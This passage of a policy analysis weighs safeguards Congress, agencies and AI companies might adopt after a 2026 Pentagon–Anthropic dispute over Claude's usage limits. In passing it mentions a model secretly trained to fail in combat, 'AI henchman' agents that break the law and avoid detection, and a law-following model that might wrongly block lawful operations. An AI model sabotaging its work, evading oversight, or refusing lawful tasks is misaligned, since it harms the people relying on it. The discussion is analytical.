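One forbidden reason is a company's refusal to waive or renegotiate a contract term. Hegseth's use of section 3252 against Anthropic would have failed on that ground alone, because he was responding to the company's refusal to give up terms the Pentagon had accepted in July 2025. A 30-day reply period would also have let Anthropic correct Emil Michael's claim that the company could switch Claude off during an operation.

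The amendment would still not have kept Claude in the Pentagon. It changes only section 3252, but the exclusion now in force rests on section 4713, which already provides for notice, with an exception for urgent cases. Hegseth could have used section 4713 alone. The committee's papers also do not show whether the House kept Whitesides's wording in the bill it passed.

To change the result, Congress would have to write a new definition into section 4713. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by the technology trade association CCIA, explains that the majority read "deny" to mean "to decline to grant or allow", so a supplier that openly limits its product can fit the definition without deceiving anyone. Congress could require hostile intent or concealment instead. The law would then still cover a company that secretly trained a model to fail in combat,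 and the Pentagon could deal with an openly restrictive supplier by not buying from it. Congress would also have to put a short time limit on urgent exclusions. Otherwise, officials could skip the hearing and leave the exclusion in place.

An official can get around any list of forbidden reasons by giving a different one, so the protection depends on whether judges can look behind the stated reason. Endrias and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Pentagon’s Anthropic Designation Won’t Survive First Contact with Legal System*, point out that section 3252 restricts court review when the Pentagon limits disclosure of its decision. They thought Anthropic could overcome this restriction, partly because Hegseth had already announced his reasons publicly; a secretary who kept them private would be harder to challenge.

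### Limits on the Defense Production Act

Representative Warren Davidson, an Ohio Republican, sponsors the main bill to revise the Act, the U.S. House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). Liccardo praised the bill for confining Title I to declared national emergencies, but its emergency condition and one-year limit apply only when the government controls a material's general distribution in the civilian market. An order to supply Claude to the Pentagon without restrictions would probably not trigger either limit.

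The bill might even make it easier to force a company to retrain a model, because it would let agencies waive or revise regulations to speed up the purchase of critical technologies under Title I. Those regulations currently let a company reject an order for something it does not supply, which is one of a developer's better defenses. The bill would also raise the maximum fine for disobeying an order from $10,000 to $100,000. Davidson submitted the same text as an amendment to the defense bill (House Rules Committee, *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33*, 2026).

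A limit aimed at Hegseth's threat would let the government get a product before other customers but not redesign it or rewrite its terms of use. Congress could specify in one sentence whether the Act covers products a company does not ordinarily supply. The military might need a modified model quickly in a real emergency, so the law could let the government require changes for a few weeks with a judge's approval. This limit would have removed one of Hegseth's two threats in February, but it would have changed little afterward because he carried out the other one.

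### Banning the disputed uses by law

In March, Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, introduced the most direct ban, which would apply whichever company's model the Pentagon used. The U.S. Senate's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* (2026) would forbid the Pentagon from using AI to monitor, track, profile or target people in the United States without an "individualized, articulable legal basis." The ban would apply "regardless of the origin of the data used," including to records bought from data brokers. The bill would also bar autonomous weapons from using lethal force without appropriate human judgment and bar AI from launching a nuclear weapon.

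The defense secretary could waive the weapons rule for up to a year at a time, but not the surveillance rule. He would have to certify that extraordinary circumstances required the waiver and that the system was no more likely to go wrong than trained people doing the same job. The bill also urges the armed forces to adopt AI "aggressively." An expert quoted in Responsible Statecraft says it is misleading to call this kind of legislation a prohibition on military AI.

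Slotkin's bill covers only the Pentagon, so a civilian agency could run the same analysis. Senator Adam Schiff's HALO Act would extend its restrictions to intelligence and logistical support that the Pentagon gives other agencies, MeriTalk reported, but not to those agencies' own systems. Slotkin's bill also names no penalty and gives nobody a right to sue. Enforcement would depend on Congress finding out about violations, many of which would be classified.

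The Senate Armed Services Committee put a different text into its defense bill on June 10. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that autonomous weapons would need human supervision, a way to stop them, and records of how they selected targets. The text is less specific about domestic surveillance than the rival Democratic bills. The House bill mostly requires the Pentagon to update its own directive. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) suggests that Congress write parts of that directive into law for a year or two, so that Congress has to revisit rules that may go out of date.

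The defense bill is therefore more likely to produce rules on weapons than on surveillance. If Ezra Klein is right that the talks between Anthropic and the Pentagon broke down over the surveillance limit, rules on surveillance are the greater need.

A ban like Slotkin's would probably have done more than any other proposal to prevent the supply chain dispute. Rozenshtein argued in February that Anthropic would have been far more comfortable selling to the military if Congress had set rules on weapons and surveillance. With the ban in place, Anthropic could have agreed to "all lawful uses" because the uses it feared would have been illegal, and Hegseth would have had no company-imposed limits to object to. The ban would not have affected the export order, which concerned who could use a model.

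### A published review process for new models

In June, Anthropic and OpenAI both asked the administration to replace case-by-case decisions with a fixed process, according to Axios. OpenAI wrote that the approval process it had just gone through for GPT-5.6 should not become "the long-term default." Trump's executive order of June 2 provides for a voluntary review, but it does not limit what the Commerce Department may do to companies, whether or not they take part.

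A process that limited the Commerce Department would have officials run the same published test on every model above a certain level of capability. If a model failed, they would give the developer their evidence and a deadline to fix the problem. A judge could review any restriction.

Under such a process, Commerce would have had to test Amazon's bypass against other models on sale before issuing the June order. Anthropic says the other models it tried found the same flaws. Anthropic would also have had more than the 90 minutes it was given. If the test had shown a real danger, Commerce could still have restricted Fable 5, and would have had a much stronger case for doing so.

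Officials could bypass the process by declaring an emergency or sending another private letter under export law. Congress would therefore have to make the new process the only route for restricting a model's release, apart from a brief emergency hold. Without that rule, developers would face both a formal review and the threat Jeffrey Kessler described to Congress.

No bill that does this was close to passing in December. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, was rewriting the FRONTIER Act and might go ahead without her Republican co-author. According to Lau and colleagues, the changes include more reporting of safety incidents and audits of AI systems that help build new models. The government would learn more about developers, but the changes do not limit how it may use that information. Leadership Now Project, a business leaders' group, wants the government to have authority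 to halt models that pose a catastrophic risk. Whether that would be safer than export letters depends on how precisely Congress defines the risk.

### Making government demands visible

The reporting rules in this year's bills mostly require companies to give information to the government. In October, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed such a rule for companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) reports that these companies would have to disclose who can access their model weights, certify their reports every 90 days, and report incidents such as stolen weights within 72 hours. The Pentagon has good reason to want this information, because a stolen or sabotaged model could do great harm. But the reports would also give officials a list of faults to raise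 in the next contract negotiation.

One safeguard would require officials to put in writing any request that an AI company change its developer policy, send the request to a committee of Congress, and publish it after a delay with the classified parts removed. There is some precedent for this, since technology companies already publish counts of government demands for user data. Officials could evade the rule by making a request over the phone or only hinting at it. Congress could make evasion riskier by letting employees report unrecorded requests.

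Commerce could publish its one-company orders without waiting for Congress. After the June order, Just Security called on the department to explain what threat it saw, what Anthropic had to do about it, and whether other models might have the same weakness. Some technical details would have to stay secret until developers had fixed the flaw. Publishing the rest would have let competitors and customers judge whether Commerce was applying the same standard to everyone.

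Congress already requires the Pentagon to notify it within 30 days of waiving the department's autonomous weapons directive, and to file annual reports on such weapons through 2029, according to Basumallik and colleagues. The Pentagon does not have to report when a waiver lasts longer than planned. The Senate's defense bill would add briefings and an oversight board for the Pentagon's shareholdings in companies (Williams, 2026, *NDAA provisions would reshape Pentagon’s use of ownership stakes in private companies*). Those rules might not cover a stake in OpenAI held by another department.

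Schiff's HALO Act would protect personnel who report misuse of AI, safety concerns or violations of civil liberties, and give them confidential and anonymous ways to report. These protections would be less useful in a surveillance program run mostly by AI models, because few people would witness any misuse.

Disclosure would matter most when a company quietly gives in to government pressure, as the phone companies did after 2001 and as an unknown number of AI companies may have done since. It would have helped somewhat in June, when four House members had to write to Lutnick for basic facts. It would have changed little in the Pentagon dispute, because Trump and Hegseth announced almost everything on social media.

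### Several suppliers and an orderly way out

In *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute*, Daniel Castro (2026) of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a research institute, argues that the February dispute was an ordinary disagreement over a purchase until officials threatened to use powers meant for other purposes. Castro thinks a buyer and a seller who cannot agree should be able to walk away.

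A government and an AI company can end a contract more easily when the government has other suppliers. In May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to put their AI on classified networks "for lawful operational use", Vincent reports. The agreements make the Pentagon less dependent on any one company, including companies that refuse its terms. But the eight firms accepted similar wording, so having more suppliers has not given the Pentagon a choice of limits on how it uses AI.

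A chip shortage may have helped Anthropic more. The Decoder's *Anthropic may keep supplying Claude to the NSA* relays a New York Times report that the National Security Agency was finalizing a contract for Mythos. The agency lacked enough new chips to run the latest models from OpenAI and others, but Mythos also runs on older chips. The draft contract reportedly barred the model from processing Americans' data and left out the phrase "any lawful use." Those terms would roughly restore one of Anthropic's two limits at one agency. The White House wanted to use the contract as a template for other companies. If it does, the Pentagon's defeat of Anthropic will have been less complete than it looked in September. Anthropic could lose this advantage once the agency has enough new chips.

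Customers also rewarded Anthropic for refusing. *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, by Harris and Cho, reports that Claude became the most popular free iPhone app in the United States on February 28. Anthropic reported annualized revenue of $14 billion in mid-February and more than $47 billion in May. Most of that growth probably came from better products. A smaller firm without a famous chatbot could not count on the same support.

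Exit terms would settle in advance how the government and a company end a contract. They could promise six months of continued service, help with moving to a competitor, and no penalty beyond the loss of the contract. Amodei had offered such help anyway. Exit terms could not stop a secretary from invoking a statute to exclude the company, but they would make it harder for him to find that no less intrusive measure was available, since the contract would describe one. That might have helped Anthropic with both designations. Exit terms would not have affected the export order, which did not involve a contract.

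### Company rules that are hard to drop

A company can also limit its own ability to give in to pressure. For example, its charter could require a vote of independent directors and 60 days' public notice before it loosens a usage policy. Even frightened executives could not then meet an official's three-day deadline, and employees and customers would have two months to object.

Anthropic and OpenAI already have unusual ownership structures. A trust whose members hold no shares in Anthropic can elect a majority of the company's board, and a nonprofit foundation controls OpenAI's board. The trust and the foundation can replace executives who abandon their company's mission, but neither structure requires a public vote before the company changes a usage policy. A large enough majority of Anthropic's shareholders can also alter the trust without the trustees' consent, and investors facing the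 loss of billions of dollars might do so.

Binding rules that restrict changes to a company's terms do not protect it against a valid legal order, and they could make a dispute worse. The Pentagon might consider a company that cannot change its terms even less reliable than one that refuses to. Anthropic refused in February without a binding rule, so a rule would not have changed that decision. A rule might have slowed the commitments Anthropic made to the government in June, but both models were switched off, so delay would have cost the company a great deal of money.

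### Joint commitments and antitrust law

If every leading developer kept the same limit, the government could not play one off against another. Companies have made joint promises before. Castro mentions a group of them that signed an open letter pledging not to weaponize general-purpose robots.

A joint refusal to sell is riskier than a joint letter, because antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree on the terms they will offer a customer. On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, they claim that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement when they publicly supported slowing AI development. The case may fail, since several people can hold the same opinion without agreeing to act together. But a signed pledge to refuse Pentagon contracts would give a plaintiff much better evidence of an agreement.

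Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Sam Altman said safety work need not wait for one. In November, most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. The Defense Production Act already offers an antitrust defense for voluntary agreements, but only for those the government sponsors. The government is very unlikely to sponsor an agreement among companies to refuse its own demands.

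Companies can avoid most of the danger of acting together if each publishes its own policy and decides alone whether to keep it. But they then lose the assurance that the others will also resist government pressure, which was the reason to coordinate. A common front would also add to the private power that Noah Smith fears. A law that binds every supplier would achieve the same uniformity without a cartel.

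### Training models to refuse unlawful orders

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes a safeguard inside the model. It argues that AI agents in high-stakes jobs, above all in government, should obey the people they work for only within the law. It calls an agent that would break the law for its user, and try not to get caught, an "AI henchman." Older proposals tried to translate statutes into computer code, but the paper argues that this is no longer necessary because current models can read laws and reason about them.

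A developer could train a model on many lawful and unlawful requests and reward it for refusing the unlawful ones. The model would learn to check before each important step whether it would break core parts of constitutional or criminal law. It might then refuse, ask for the legal basis, or refer the matter to a human lawyer. This would restore some of the resistance that Johnnie Walters offered President Nixon.

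In principle, a law-following model is compatible with Hegseth's clause, since a government that wants only lawful uses loses nothing when the model refuses unlawful ones. This is harder to apply when the law is unclear. Government lawyers can usually write an opinion that a program is legal, as they did for the warrantless surveillance after 2001, and courts may take years to rule otherwise. A model would be a weak check if it always accepted such opinions, but if it overruled them it might block lawful operations, and training it to do so could get its developer excluded under the D.C. Circuit's reading of "manipulate". The model may also see too little of a program to tell that it is unlawful.

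A more basic objection is that law-following AI shifts power to whoever writes the model's rules. Someone has to choose which laws the model follows, whose interpretation it accepts and how likely a violation must be before it refuses. At present the developer, whose staff are unelected, makes those choices. If the government controls the developer, the same training could produce a model that refuses to help the president's opponents on the grounds that their requests are illegal. O'Keefe and colleagues reduce the problem by starting from law that legislatures and courts have already made, but that law still has to be interpreted.

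Anthropic and OpenAI both publish long documents describing how their models should behave, which makes abuse easier to spot because outsiders can test public models against them. Anthropic's document says that Claude should refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. But it covers the company's general-access models, and some specialized models do not fully fit it. Outsiders also cannot test the models that governments use for classified work. An independent body with security clearances could test these models, but its members would need protection from dismissal by the officials whose systems they examined.

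Law-following training would probably not have prevented either dispute. Anthropic wanted to rule out uses that existing law may allow, and the June order was about foreign users. Such training becomes more valuable once a law like Slotkin's exists, because the ban then no longer depends entirely on people noticing violations.

### The safeguards against the five premises

The table compares each safeguard with the five premises: leverage (1), compelled change (2), easier further demands (3), spread to other companies and subjects (4), and the loss of checks on state power (5). In the last two columns, each safeguard is assumed to have been in force at the time and to have worked as intended.

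| Safeguard | Premises it weakens | Status in December 2026 | Effect on the Pentagon dispute | Effect on the export order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower exclusion law, with notice | 1, 3 | Liccardo's amendment failed; Whitesides's covers only section 3252 | Large if it covered both statutes | None |
| No forced product changes under the Defense Production Act | 1, 2 | Missing from Davidson's changes to Title I | Small; one threat fewer | None |
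| Bans on the disputed uses | 4, 5 | Weapons rules in the Senate committee's bill; weaker on surveillance | Large; little left to dispute | None |
| Published review process | 1, 3, 4 | Voluntary review only | None | Large |
| Disclosure and whistleblower protection | 3, 4, 5 | Proposed in part | Small; already public | Moderate |
| Several suppliers and exit terms | 1, 2 | Eight other suppliers; exit terms depend on each contract | Moderate | None |
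| Company rules that are hard to drop | 2 | Partial, at Anthropic and OpenAI | None; Anthropic refused anyway | Small; slower concessions |
| Joint commitments | 1, 4 | Legally risky | Large if every developer had refused | Small |
| Law-following AI with published rules | 5 | A research proposal; developers publish some rules | Small without new laws | None |
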